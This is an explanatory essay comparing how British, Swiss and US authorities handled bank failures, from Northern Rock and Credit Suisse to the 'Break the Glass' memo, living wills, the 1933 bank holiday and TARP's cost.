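With no buyer, the authorities turned to a loan. They planned to announce it on Monday 17 September but moved the date up because of rumors. At 8.30 p.m. on Thursday 13 September, the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked for and received emergency support. Officials finished negotiating the terms overnight and announced them at 7 a.m. on Friday, according to the *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report*. Queues formed outside branches that day, the bank's website collapsed and callers could not get through. It was the first run on a bank's retail deposits in Britain since Victorian times.

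Depositors had good reason to queue. British deposit insurance covered the first £2,000 in full and 90 percent of the next £33,000, so a saver with £35,000 in a failed bank would have lost £3,300 and might have waited months for the rest. In *Lessons from the Northern Rock Episode*, the economist David Mayes emphasizes the delay, which he calls a liquidity loss, because depositors who will eventually get their money back may still run if they cannot use it in the meantime. The loan gave the bank cash but gave customers no promise about their own accounts, and news of it showed them that the bank was in trouble. They withdrew £4.6 billion over a few days, according to Bdaily (2009).

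Late on Monday 17 September, Darling announced that the government would guarantee all existing deposits at Northern Rock. The queues soon disappeared. Darling did not need a new law for this, and could have made the promise on Friday morning, when the loan was announced. The Treasury extended the guarantee in October and again in December, as the Treasury Committee (2008) records.

### Five months to find an owner

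The guarantee ended the run, but Northern Rock still could not fund itself. The Treasury looked for a private buyer and discussed with the European Commission how much help it could legally give. On 21 January 2008 it offered to turn the Bank of England's loan into government-backed bonds, which would make a purchase easier to finance. It received two serious proposals, one from a group led by Virgin and one from the bank's own management. On 17 February Darling rejected both as poor value for taxpayers and announced that the government would nationalize the bank.

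Nationalizing Northern Rock required a new law. The government introduced the bill on 19 February, and it became law on 21 February, so Parliament accounted for about three days of the five-month delay. Ministers had spent the rest looking for an alternative to nationalization. They had time to do this because depositors were no longer leaving.

Delay still did harm. Edward Leigh, chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, said in 2009 that Northern Rock had gone on to make £750 million of high-risk loans while the Treasury was spending billions to stabilize it. The Treasury also failed to check the quality of the bank's loans when it nationalized it, or to challenge a forecast that house prices would stay roughly level until 2012. Even so, the committee accepted that nationalization was the best option for taxpayers. The Treasury "must never again be so ill-prepared", Leigh said, according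 to UK Parliament's *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009). A simulated crisis in 2004 had exposed gaps in the arrangements for failing banks, but the Treasury had not made closing them a priority.

The Treasury Committee mainly blamed Northern Rock's directors for a "reckless business model", but also criticized the FSA. It called for new legislation with cross-party support. The February 2008 law gave ministers power to take over other banks too, but only for a year. The Banking Act 2009 replaced it with a permanent resolution process. The Bank of England could transfer a failing bank to a private buyer or a bridge bank, and the Treasury could take it into temporary public ownership, all without shareholders' consent. The Act became law in February 2009, 17 months after the run.

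### Seven months of warning at Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse made a net loss of 32.3 billion Swiss francs from 2012 to 2022. Over roughly the same period it paid its staff 31.7 billion francs in bonuses and other variable pay. (A franc was worth a little over a dollar in March 2023.) These figures come from the Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024), the most detailed account of what Swiss officials did. The committee held 79 hearings and read internal records from the government and the banks, but the records have gaps. Nobody took minutes when the authorities' steering committee met between 17 and 19 March 2023. Officials had also held earlier talks with the bank in what they called "non-meetings", many of which left no record of what the participants said.

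Switzerland also had three authorities. The Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA) supervised banks and handled resolution, the Swiss National Bank (SNB) was the central bank, and the finance ministry was responsible for policy and public money. The Federal Council, the country's seven-member government, made the most important decisions.

Like the FSA, FINMA had made a weak bank look stronger. In 2017 it allowed Credit Suisse's parent company to value its subsidiaries more generously when reporting its capital. Without this concession, the parent's capital ratio would have fallen from 10 percent at the end of 2019 to 5 percent in the third quarter of 2022, well below the legal minimum. The committee found the concession lawful but inappropriate, because FINMA had interpreted its legal powers very broadly. It also criticized the concession for hiding the problem at a time when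 Credit Suisse might have raised capital more easily.

The SNB began checking Credit Suisse's cash every day in June 2022, and on 3 August officials from all three authorities held a special meeting to discuss it. In early October a journalist's tweet about the collapse of a large bank set off rumors about Credit Suisse. Customers had withdrawn about 130 billion francs by 22 December.

Officials used these months to prepare. The SNB's chairman sounded out UBS's chairman at a conference in Washington in October. In November FINMA and American and British regulators practiced valuing the bank for a resolution. Government lawyers confirmed that the Federal Council could use emergency powers to back central bank loans. At the end of December FINMA told Credit Suisse to list possible buyers and set up a data room where they could examine its records, and the bank did so in January.

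The government was less well prepared. Since 2016, international standard-setters had advised countries to create a public liquidity backstop, a government guarantee for central bank loans to a bank that has run out of good collateral. FINMA and the SNB wanted one by 2018, but the Federal Council did not settle the backstop's main features until spring 2022. The council called a special meeting for 4 November 2022 to consider introducing it by decree. The finance minister, Ueli Maurer, had the meeting canceled, partly because Credit Suisse feared that the public would react badly.

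Maurer also briefed his colleagues only orally, to prevent leaks. Fed lawyers had kept their advice off paper in 1932 because they feared how President Hoover might use it. Maurer's precaution was more understandable, since a leak could have started another run, but it left the other ministers poorly informed. When he handed over to Karin Keller-Sutter at the end of the year, he told her the bank's situation was stable.

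### From Wednesday noon to Sunday evening

On Wednesday 15 March 2023, the chairman of Saudi National Bank, a large shareholder in Credit Suisse, said the bank would not invest more in it. The heads of the Swiss authorities met at noon and gave themselves until Sunday evening to find a solution, before markets opened on Monday. At 4 p.m. they were discussing a merger with UBS, whose chairman had brought a page of conditions.

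Credit Suisse asked the SNB for emergency loans at about 9 p.m. and announced the request during the night. The SNB approved the loans on Thursday morning, under powers it already had. As at Northern Rock, a public loan did not end the run. Credit Suisse's cash position worsened so badly that it had to ask for more on Friday. The SNB had argued in December that emergency lending could deal with a sudden loss of confidence but not with a long decline in trust.

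On Thursday afternoon the Federal Council issued a temporary emergency ordinance under Articles 184 and 185 of the constitution, which let it do so without asking parliament first. The ordinance created the backstop that the government had been considering for years, and let the SNB lend more in return for priority over other creditors in a bankruptcy. It took effect at 7 p.m., about 31 hours after the officials' first meeting, but the government did not publish it until Sunday.

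Finding terms that both banks would accept took longer. UBS wanted the government to share any losses on the assets it was taking over. UBS agreed to the merger in principle on Saturday afternoon and settled the government guarantee with officials that evening. Credit Suisse had no direct part in that agreement, and its chairman learned only on Saturday evening that UBS was offering 1 billion francs. Credit Suisse called the terms unacceptable. On Sunday officials warned its chairman that they would liquidate the bank without a deal, and they increased the guarantee to get UBS to pay more.

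UBS finally agreed to pay 3 billion francs in its own shares for Credit Suisse, which the stock market had valued at more than 7 billion francs on Friday evening. The Federal Council amended the emergency ordinance to let the sale go ahead without a vote by either bank's shareholders. In 2008, Barclays had needed a shareholder vote before it could guarantee Lehman's trades, and British regulators had refused to waive it.

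The authorities made up to 257 billion francs available:

| Support | Available (billion francs) | Used (billion francs) |
|---|---|---|
| SNB loans under existing powers | 48 | 48 |
| Further SNB loans with priority in bankruptcy | 100 | 50 |
| SNB loans with a government guarantee | 100 | 70 |
| Government guarantee against UBS's losses | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 257 | 168 |

The loss guarantee would have applied only after UBS had lost 5 billion francs on the covered assets. UBS gave up both government guarantees on 11 August 2023, and they cost taxpayers nothing. Officials could not have known this in March, so the good outcome does not show that they priced the risk correctly.

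FINMA also ordered Credit Suisse to write off all its Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which had a face value of about 16.5 billion francs. AT1 bonds pay higher interest because investors can lose everything if the bank gets into certain kinds of trouble. Shareholders normally lose all their money before bondholders lose any, but Credit Suisse's shareholders received 3 billion francs while its AT1 bondholders received nothing.

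Officials had two fallback options on Sunday, temporary public ownership and FINMA's restructuring plan, which they considered risky. The Federal Council also thought about forcing the sale through. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee could not establish which of these the Council would have chosen, and concluded that the authorities had apparently not agreed on a plan B. UBS was the only realistic buyer, which must have helped it in the negotiations.

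The Competition Commission normally reviews mergers, but it heard about this one on Friday 17 March, had no time to study it and left the decision to FINMA. In September 2023 the commission reported that the merged bank might be dominant in six markets that needed a closer look, but FINMA decided no further review was necessary.

### Parliament's refusal and the inquiry

The Federal Council needed parliamentary approval for the two guarantees, worth 109 billion francs. In urgent cases a delegation of six members can give it on parliament's behalf, and the delegation sent its approval at 5:47 p.m. on Sunday. The full parliament met in a special session in April. The upper house, the Council of States, approved the credits, but the lower house, the National Council, rejected them twice. Congress could have stopped TARP by voting no, but the Swiss parliament's refusal had no legal effect on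 the rescue because the delegation's approval had already allowed the government to commit the money.

In June 2023 both houses of parliament set up an investigation committee, which reported in December 2024. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024) blamed the crisis on years of mismanagement at Credit Suisse. It did not find that official misconduct had caused the crisis, and it credited the authorities with preventing a global financial crisis. But it criticized the slow work on the backstop, which parliament had still not approved, and the poor flow of information to the Federal Council. All 14 members agreed that the use of emergency powers had been lawful, according to finews.asia's *CS-PUK Criticizes Lack of Early Crisis Detection*.

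### The bonds in court

About 3,000 bondholders challenged the write-off of their AT1 bonds, an important part of the rescue, in some 360 cases. On 1 October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled in the first of these cases that FINMA's write-off order was unlawful, as it explained in *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025).

The court first examined the bond contracts, which allowed a write-off if a defined event showed that the bank was no longer viable. It held that no such event had occurred, because Credit Suisse met its capital requirements on 19 March and the government and the SNB had given it cash, not capital. FINMA therefore needed a clear legal basis for taking the bondholders' property. The Federal Council had tried to provide one that same Sunday by adding Article 5a to the emergency ordinance, but the court found the article unconstitutional, partly because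 it went beyond what the constitution allows in emergency ordinances. According to DLA Piper (2025), the court also rejected FINMA's argument that its order was a political act of state security that no court could review.

This ruling does not undo the sale to UBS, and the court has not yet decided whether anyone must restore the bonds. FINMA (2025) announced that it would appeal to the Federal Supreme Court, Switzerland's highest court. The lower court then put the other cases on hold until that appeal is decided (Federal Administrative Court, *Suspension of AT1 cases*, 2025). The appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026).

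The government has done better in other cases. In July 2026 a New York appeals court dismissed an appeal by bondholders who had sued Switzerland there (Frank, *CS-Übernahme*, 2026). The Federal Supreme Court has also rejected a claim for damages against the state and upheld the use of emergency powers (Feller and Frey, *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*, 2026). In October 2026 it ruled that the finance ministry had lawfully canceled bonuses for Credit Suisse's top three levels of management, although a lower court had held that the ministry could only suspend them (*Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut*, 2026). These rulings suggest that the highest court gives the government more room in a crisis than the lower court did, although canceling an executive's bonus differs from wiping out an investor's bond.

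### Capital reform, three and a half years later

Switzerland now has one giant bank instead of two, and its legislators are still arguing about how to make that bank, UBS, safer. They disagree mainly about its foreign subsidiaries. If a parent bank pays for subsidiaries partly with borrowed money, a fall in their value reduces the capital that protects its Swiss business. Selling them at a low price in a crisis can then weaken the parent, a problem that limited Credit Suisse's options.

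The Federal Council wanted UBS to back the full value of its foreign subsidiaries with shareholders' funds. On 23 September 2026 the Council of States voted 29 to 16 for 90 percent instead (trend.at, *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament*, 2026). UBS estimates that a 90 percent requirement would add about $16 billion to its main operating company's capital requirement (EconoTimes, *Swiss Lawmakers Advance 90% Capital Proposal for Foreign Subsidiaries*, 2026). On 24 November the National Council's economic committee also backed 90 percent (*Lex UBS*, 2026), by a narrow majority (Bilanz, *Nationalratskommission bestätigt dickeren UBS-Kapitalpuffer*, 2026). The decision then passed to the full National Council.

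### Which rescue was faster?

| Interval | Northern Rock | Credit Suisse |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities first discuss the bank's trouble together, to acute stage | 30 days | 224 days |
| Acute stage to the decision that ended the panic | under 4 days | just over 4 days |
| Acute stage to the decision on who would own the bank | 157 days | just over 4 days |
| First joint discussion to the decision on ownership | 187 days | 228 days |

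In the table, the acute stage begins with the BBC's report on 13 September 2007 for Northern Rock and the Saudi chairman's remark on 15 March 2023 for Credit Suisse. Measured from those dates, the Swiss settled the bank's ownership far faster than the British. Measured from when the authorities first discussed the problem together, the Swiss took six weeks longer. They moved quickly in March largely because officials had already approached UBS and checked the legal basis for emergency loans in the preceding months.

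Britain could take longer than Switzerland because it had found a way to stop the run on Northern Rock without settling the bank's future. Swiss officials' loans had not restored confidence in Credit Suisse, and they believed they had to sell the bank or take it over before Monday. Gaps in the law explain less of the difference in speed. The Swiss filled theirs by ordinance in a little over a day, and the British Parliament needed only three days once ministers asked.

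The two cases differ in too many other ways to show how much any of this mattered. Credit Suisse was several times larger and did business all over the world, so foreign regulators pressed for a quick merger. In both cases a larger rival wanted public support to buy the bank, but the Swiss authorities agreed to provide it and the British refused. The Swiss also had 15 years of other countries' bank failures to learn from. Historians tend to pick these two rescues because one was slow and the other fast, which makes any other difference between them look like an explanation.

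Britain's rescue of Bradford & Bingley, another mortgage lender, offers a closer comparison with Northern Rock. The bank lost the confidence of its depositors and investors in September 2008, when the Treasury still had its temporary powers from February. The FSA ruled on Saturday 27 September that the bank could no longer take deposits, and by Monday morning the Treasury had transferred its savings accounts and branches to the Spanish bank Santander and nationalized the rest. With the new powers, the same government took a weekend to do what had taken five months with Northern Rock. But officials also had experience from that rescue, a buyer was ready, and Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt two weeks earlier.

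## Plans written before the crisis: "Break the Glass" and living wills

Swiss officials moved quickly in March 2023 partly because they had approached UBS and checked the law months earlier. Some governments prepare more formally by writing plans for the failure of a large bank or the whole financial system. In 2008 the US Treasury had a ten-page memo of emergency options. By 2023 American and Swiss authorities had far longer plans, called living wills, for resolving many of their largest banks. In both years officials departed from the plans but used parts of them.

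### The "Break the Glass" memo

When Paulson became Treasury Secretary in 2006, he told his staff to prepare for a financial shock. Swagel recalls that Paulson was thinking of 1998, when Russia's default brought down the hedge fund LTCM. His staff considered terrorist attacks, blackouts, a default by a foreign government, the failure of a major firm, and huge losses at hedge funds. Hedge funds lost heavily in 2007 and 2008, but Swagel does not think they were the main source of the crisis.

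After Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, Swagel and another Treasury official, Neel Kashkari, wrote a memo called "Break the Glass: Bank Recapitalization Plan". The name refers to a fire alarm behind glass. The memo set out four ways to help banks that had too little capital. Swagel and Kashkari revised it more than a dozen times in March and April while discussing it with the Fed, and in April Paulson took them to present it to Bernanke. The objections in the table come from Treasury officials' later accounts.

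| Option | Main objection | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Buy banks' bad mortgage assets | Adds capital only if the government overpays | TARP's original purpose, dropped in November 2008 |
| Insure those assets | Hides the cost to taxpayers | The government agreed to insure assets at Citigroup and Bank of America |
| Refinance risky mortgages into government-guaranteed loans | Rewards people who bought homes they could not afford | A smaller program, which Congress created in July 2008, refinanced few loans |
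| Buy shares in banks | Gives the government influence over private banks | TARP's first large program, in October 2008 |

Buying a bank's assets and insuring them can give the bank a similar subsidy. Suppose a bank owns a mortgage asset worth $60. If the Treasury buys it for $80, the bank gets a $20 subsidy. If the Treasury instead guarantees that the asset will sell for $80, and charges nothing for the guarantee, it will probably pay the same $20 later. Swagel thinks politicians prefer insurance because the subsidy is harder to see.

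Paulson liked the first option best. The memo proposed a $500 billion fund, with private managers handling the assets. Swagel and Kashkari started from an outside estimate that US financial firms would lose $250 billion on mortgage securities. They calculated that a mix of asset purchases, share purchases and new private investment would roughly offset those losses.

All four options needed new legislation, and Treasury officials did not ask for it that spring because they expected Congress to refuse and feared how markets would react. The economy was still growing, and households were just starting to receive tax rebates from a stimulus law Congress had passed in February. Swagel also thought it unimaginable that Congress would create such a fund and let it sit unused, so the Treasury couldn't get the money in advance.

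In September Paulson asked Congress for a larger version of the fund. The memo had helped him choose quickly, but it did not prepare the Treasury to carry out his choice. Kashkari later described the memo as "No details, just concepts" (McCormick 2023, *Break the Glass*). The Treasury still had to design its auctions after TARP became law, which was one reason it turned to buying shares instead.

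Officials also had to work out the terms of the share purchases in October. They first planned to match the money a bank raised from private investors, but dropped the idea because even the strongest banks could hardly sell shares. The final program let each bank sell the government preferred stock worth 1 to 3 percent of its risk-weighted assets, up to $25 billion. Jester and colleagues had doubted that asset purchases would be enough, so they wanted the law to give the Treasury broad authority. That authority saved more time than the memo did, because the Treasury could change its plan without returning to Congress.

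The option of insuring assets returned in the TARP law, which required the Treasury to set up a guarantee program. The U.S. Treasury's *Report to Congress Pursuant to Section 102* (2008) reserved the program for very important institutions at high risk of losing the market's confidence because of their bad assets.

### Who writes a living will, and who judges it

A living will is a plan, filed in advance, for resolving a bank if it fails. Most large US banks belong to a holding company, a parent that may also own other financial businesses. The parent and the bank file separate plans because different laws govern their failure.

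Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act requires the largest holding companies to write plans for going through ordinary bankruptcy without seriously harming the financial system. The Fed and the FDIC review these plans together. If both find that a plan is not credible, the company must correct it. If it doesn't, they can impose stricter capital requirements or limit its growth.

Bankruptcy might still be too slow or too damaging, so Title II of the same act lets the government put the FDIC in charge of a failing financial company instead. The FDIC does its own planning for these takeovers, but in 2023 its inspector general, an internal watchdog, found that it had no documented plan for taking over several such companies in the same crisis (FDIC Office of Inspector General (2023)).

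An insured bank cannot use either process. The FDIC takes it over under the ordinary rules for failed banks, and the bank's living will is meant to give the FDIC the information it needs to do so. A useful plan names possible buyers for the whole bank and for its parts, estimates how much cash the bank would need, and explains how to keep essential services running and what to tell the public. The FDIC reviews the plan, sends comments and writes its own assessment of how to resolve the bank. In early 2023 it was starting to rate banks on five factors, including how complex they were and how much disruption their failure would cause.

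Switzerland also has two plans for each global bank, according to the law firm Homburger's *Deep Dive Parent Bank Resolution Planning* (2025). FINMA prepares one to resolve the whole group. The other, the Swiss emergency plan, would keep essential services running at a separate Swiss subsidiary but would probably bankrupt the parent. FINMA grades the emergency planning of the country's five most important banks green, yellow or red, with red meaning a bank has no plan in place (Al Arabiya, *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn Swiss watchdog says*, 2023).

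### The American plans in March 2023

The FDIC had required plans from banks with at least $50 billion in assets since 2012. In November 2018 it suspended the requirement while it considered changing the rule, and in January 2021 it lifted the suspension only for banks above $100 billion. Without the suspension, SVB would probably have filed its first plan in 2019 and Signature in 2021, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024).

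SVB filed its first resolution plan on 1 December 2022, and the FDIC was still reviewing it when the bank failed fourteen weeks later. GAO's *Preliminary Review of Agency Actions Related to March 2023 Bank Failures* (2023) reports that such reviews usually took five to six months, and that the plan did not initially seem thorough to the FDIC. The plan named no likely buyers for the bank or any part of it, and lacked details about the bank's cash needs and crisis communications. Signature's first plan was not due until June 2023, so the FDIC had none for that bank when it failed.

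The inspector general compared what happened to SVB, Signature and First Republic with the FDIC's own timetable for how a large regional bank might fail. First Republic, a California bank with $229 billion in assets, lost many of its deposits in the panic after SVB's collapse, and failed on 1 May.

| | On a watch list | Under heightened monitoring | Final preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDIC's timetable | 270 days | 180 days | 90 days |
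| SVB | 323 days | none | 1 day |
| Signature | 345 days | none | 2 days |
| First Republic | none | 48 days | 4 days |

SVB and Signature spent longer on the watch list than the timetable allowed for, so the FDIC had warning that they might be in trouble. But it had expected to do most of the practical work in the next two stages, which together were supposed to take nine months.

### Preparing to sell a failed bank

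To sell a failed bank, the FDIC draws up a list of possible bidders and lets them study the bank's records in an online "data room." It asks each bidder's supervisor for approval, then checks the offers against the least-cost rule. Most of this goes faster if the records are in order and the FDIC already knows who might be interested.

Neither SVB nor the FDIC was ready when the bank failed. The FDIC had split responsibility between two divisions. One planned for the failure of banks with more than $100 billion in assets, while the other had long experience of selling smaller banks and supplied many of the staff who handled SVB's failure. The FDIC had held SVB's living will since December, but the second division received it only on 9 March, the day before the bank closed.

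The planning division had finished draft instructions for large failures only six months earlier, and its staff had marked 35 gaps in them as high priority. The instructions lacked the practical steps for letting bidders examine a bank, and didn't mention that the other division already had a guide to this. They also lacked a method for estimating what a bridge bank was worth, which the FDIC needs to compare costs. Most people in the other division did not know the new instructions and followed their procedures for smaller banks.

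On Friday 10 March the FDIC invited one financial institution into SVB's data room, a day before it opened the sale to other bidders. Better preparation would have given bidders more time, but they could still have bid only for the insured deposits until officials invoked the systemic risk exception.

Other preparations, which did not depend on the living wills of SVB or Signature, worked. The FDIC had already written template documents for creating a bridge bank and had updated the charter documents with the Comptroller of the Currency. It also had a program for finding chief executives. Officials said this work let them set up two bridge banks and choose their leaders quickly.

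First Republic's failure went more smoothly. The bank had filed its third living will in December 2022, and staff from the second division had seen it. They also had time to write a detailed plan for the resolution. The FDIC sold the bank to JPMorgan Chase the day it failed, without using the systemic risk exception. This fits the idea that a mature living will helps, but the extra seven weeks of notice could explain just as much of the difference.

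*Bank resolution planning should promote preparedness not paperwork*, a commentary in American Banker, suggests that the FDIC had not finished its reviews partly because it asked banks for too much information. The FDIC was also short of staff to read it. In February 2023, 28 of the 97 posts in the branch responsible for planning were vacant. But SVB's plan also lacked information the FDIC needed the weekend after the bank failed, such as a list of potential buyers, so shorter plans would help only if they included such information.

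In July 2024 the FDIC revised its rule to require full plans from banks with at least $100 billion in assets and shorter filings from those with $50 billion to $100 billion. The revised rule also called for regular tests of whether a bank could do what its plan described, such as filling a data room with its records at the moment of failure. The inspector general made 11 further recommendations that December, including joint exercises and training for the two divisions. The FDIC agreed to all of them and set itself a deadline of 30 June 2026.

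Officials did not use Title II, the takeover process for financial companies, in these failures. Another commentator argues in American Banker's *The FDIC's resolution plan for failed megabanks is an empty promise* that SVB was a perfect chance to use it. He guesses that officials did not want to borrow from the Treasury during a political fight over the federal debt limit. But Title II does not cover insured banks, so at most officials could have used it for SVB's parent company.

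### The plan for Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse's plan was far more advanced than SVB's. The Swiss authorities came close to using it, according to *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from many countries and wrote the international standard for resolving large banks. In the months before March 2023, FINMA went through the plan in detail with American and British regulators and cut the time needed to carry it out from 7–10 days to 5. On the morning of Saturday 18 March, the foreign regulators received nearly final documents.

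The plan relied on a "bail-in", which makes investors pay for recapitalization. FINMA would have written off the shares and the AT1 bonds, then turned other bonds into new shares. In all, more than 50 billion francs of debt would have become capital. Credit Suisse would have opened on Monday with new managers, a large government-backed loan and capital equal to about 44 percent of its risk-adjusted assets, which is extremely high for a bank.

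The Swiss authorities preferred the sale to UBS for several reasons:

- **Confidence.** Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements, but customers were leaving. More capital might not have persuaded them to stay with a bank that had no convincing future of its own.
- **Contagion.** Bondholders' losses might have frightened investors in other banks, a week after the American failures.
- **Law.** Many of the bonds belonged to American investors. Under US securities law, turning their bonds into shares counted as a sale, which had to be registered or qualify for an exemption. The US regulator could not confirm an exemption in advance, so Credit Suisse had to rely on its lawyers' opinion.
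- **Precedent.** No country had resolved a global bank this way. Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, did not want Switzerland to be the first to experiment with closing one, according to BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023).

The Financial Stability Board concluded that the plan could have worked and that the board's standard was therefore sound. The foreign regulators said they were ready to support the plan. Thirteen large investors told the board in July 2023 that the market had expected bondholders to take losses and had seen Credit Suisse's problems as specific to that bank. This weakens the argument about contagion, although the investors knew by then that the panic had passed. The board was also judging its own standard, and it consulted the authorities involved as it did so. FINMA itself expected some legal and practical problems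 to remain after a bail-in.

FINMA told the board that it would have used the plan if the sale had fallen through, but the Parliamentary Investigation Committee could not establish whether the Federal Council would have agreed.

The board did find an important gap. The authorities had never prepared to sell a failed global bank to a competitor as part of a resolution, because they thought such a bank was too large and complex. Yet they chose a sale, arranged outside the resolution process. The board advised authorities to prepare several options and ways to combine them. The Swiss government agreed in its *Federal Council report on banking stability* (2024) that it needed more options and strategies for different kinds of crisis.

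### Did the plans save time?

FINMA's chief executive, Urban Angehrn, argued that the plans had given officials choices that did not exist ten years earlier (Swissinfo). Even an unused fallback can help, because officials can threaten to walk away from a bad deal. There is little sign that the plans gave officials this bargaining power at Credit Suisse, where UBS was the only realistic buyer and obtained generous support.

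Preparation most clearly saved time when officials could use it in different kinds of rescue. The Swiss government created its guarantee for central bank loans in about a day because officials had already drafted a law for it. They had designed the guarantee mainly for a bank in resolution, but used it to support a sale. The FDIC could likewise use its bridge-bank documents for any large bank.

Plans were much less useful where they assumed a particular sequence of events. The FDIC expected months between serious trouble and failure, and FINMA's plan was better at replacing lost capital than at bringing customers back. Critics can fairly say that both planned for the wrong crisis. The "Break the Glass" memo avoided that mistake by offering four options, but it was too brief for officials to carry out any of them.

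No one can say how many days the preparations saved, because there is no way to know how long the same officials would have taken without them. The FDIC and the Swiss authorities also had reason to praise their own work. The bridge banks offer the best evidence that the preparations helped, because even the inspector general, who criticized much of the FDIC's planning, found that the templates had helped the agency set up those banks promptly.

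## Measured effects of fast rescues, and their mistakes

A rescue can be fast without doing much good. To measure what it achieved, an economist has to estimate what would have happened without it, and during a panic officials do not withhold help from some banks to create a comparison group. Some studies measure how prices and deposits moved around an announcement, but the effects of individual measures are hard to separate when officials announce several together, as they did in October 2008 and March 2023. Other studies compare banks or towns that got help sooner with those that got it later. These comparisons are more precise, but they don't measure any effect the rescue had on all the banks at once.

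### Share prices and returning cash in 1933

The New York Stock Exchange closed after trading on 3 March 1933 and reopened on 15 March, when the Dow Jones index finished 15.34 percent higher. Silber tested whether ordinary price movements could explain the rise. Since Roosevelt's election, the index's daily standard deviation, a measure of its typical movement, had been 2.48 percent, which comes to about 7 percent over the eight trading days from 3 to 15 March. The rise was roughly twice that, just enough to pass the usual statistical test.

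The result depends on which months count as normal. The typical daily movement was 3.45 percent for most of 1932, and the same rise would fail the test by that standard. Silber had good reason to use the calmer, more recent period, and his results are stronger with two broader share indexes. But investors were also reacting to other news, including Roosevelt's plan to cut federal spending.

Cash is better evidence of what depositors thought. The figures in the first two columns come from Silber's weekly data on currency in circulation.

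| Date in 1933 | Currency in circulation (billion dollars) | Share of the panic withdrawals returned |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February | 5.47 | |
| 8 March | 7.25 | 0% |
| 15 March | 6.98 | 15% |
| 22 March | 6.32 | 52% |
| 29 March | 6.07 | 66% |
| 14 June | 5.44 | all |

People had taken $1.78 billion out of the banks in four weeks, and they put $1.18 billion back in the next three weeks. They did so although 4,215 banks, with nearly $4 billion in deposits, had still not reopened on 12 April.

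The economists Peter Temin and Barrie Wigmore think the bank holiday gets too much credit for the recovery. In *The End of One Big Deflation* (1988), they argue that the economy recovered because Roosevelt let the dollar fall from April onward. By July it had lost 30 to 45 percent of its value against most trading partners' currencies. Cotton and grain prices rose as the dollar fell, farmers spent some of the extra income on cars, and carmakers ordered more steel. Across the states, a dollar of farm income was associated with about four times as many car sales as a dollar of other income. In July, when Roosevelt ordered the Federal Reserve to support the dollar, the Dow fell from 108 to 88 in four days.

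Silber objects that Temin and Wigmore ignore the jump in share prices on 15 March. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Silber's mainly explains the end of the bank runs, while Temin and Wigmore's mainly explains the start of the recovery. Most of the withdrawn cash returned to the banks in March, before the dollar began to fall, but steel production dropped by 26 percent that month and rose by 46 percent in April.

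Devaluation may also have helped calm depositors. *Was the Bank Holiday of 1933 Caused by a Run on the Dollar?* (Wigmore, 1987) argues that Roosevelt's devaluation and his limits on owning gold together did more to keep the banks stable afterwards than deposit insurance did. If people had been withdrawing dollars to buy gold, the limits removed their reason to do so.

### The banks that reopened first

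Awalt and his colleagues sorted the banks in a few days, and their decisions affected those banks for years. *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions* (Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer, 2023) compares the balance sheets of US commercial banks before and after the holiday. Of the 16,790 banks in business on 6 March, 11,793 had fully reopened by the end of the month.

By July, banks that reopened in March had about 15 percent more assets, relative to the year before, than banks that reopened between April and early summer. They could also operate with less spare cash and capital. Among national banks, the early group was 6.6 percent larger at the end of 1932, 39.6 percent larger a year later, and still much larger in 1940.

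Regulators tended to reopen the stronger banks first, and those might have attracted more deposits anyway. Two findings suggest that the banks' strength is not the whole explanation. The safest-looking banks that reopened late did worse at keeping deposits than the riskiest-looking banks that reopened early. The regulators' choices were also hard to predict. A statistical model that used each bank's size, cash, capital and location predicted 77 percent of them correctly, compared with 69 percent for guessing that every bank would reopen in March.

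Jesse Jones, who headed the Reconstruction Finance Corporation under Roosevelt, admitted that many unsound banks had reopened. A few closed again within weeks. Regulators may have known more about some other banks than their accounts showed. Every version of the model predicted that Harriman National Bank in New York would reopen early, but regulators kept it shut, and its president was convicted of fraud the next year.

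Roosevelt had told radio listeners that a bank opening later was in exactly the same position as one opening on the first day, but depositors evidently disagreed. Jaremski and colleagues take this as evidence that people trusted the regulators' sorting more than an implied guarantee, since a guarantee would have covered every reopened bank equally. That counts against Silber's explanation, though not decisively, because customers who moved their accounts in March may have had no reason to move them back.

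The head start helped local banks much more than local economies. Counties where the share of banks reopening in March was 10 percentage points higher had about 6 percent more in deposits that summer and almost 2 percent more in 1941. But the study found no measurable effect on retail sales, wholesale trade, manufacturing or the number of people earning enough to file tax returns. One likely reason is that federal agencies were lending to businesses that could not borrow from a local bank. Reopening the banking system may still have helped the economy, because a comparison of counties leaves out any benefit they all shared.

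### What TARP cost and what it achieved

Early estimates of TARP's cost were far too high. In April 2009, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expected a loss of $356 billion, according to *CBO's Latest Estimate of TARP* by CRFB, a budget watchdog. The Treasury recovered its last investment in September 2023, and CBO (2024) put the final cost at $31 billion.

| Use of the money | Paid out (billion dollars) | Final cost or gain (billion dollars) |
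|---|---|---|
| Shares in banks under the main program | 205 | gain of 16 |
| Extra help for Citigroup and Bank of America | 40 | gain of 8 |
| AIG | 68 | cost of 15 |
| Car industry | 80 | cost of 12 |
| Partnerships to revive credit markets | 19 | gain of 3 |
| Help for homeowners | 31 | cost of 31 |

The table leaves out a $1 billion program for community lenders, which roughly broke even.

The gains do not show that the banks paid a fair price. Insuring a house for free gives the owner something valuable even if the house never burns down. Calomiris and Khan therefore prefer CBO's estimate from the end of 2008, which compared the Treasury's terms with those private investors were getting. CBO estimated a subsidy of $64 billion on the first $247 billion, as if the Treasury had paid $100 for shares worth $74. Calomiris and Khan think this estimate is too low, because the government was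 likely to accept worse terms if a very large bank got into more trouble, as it later did with Citigroup.

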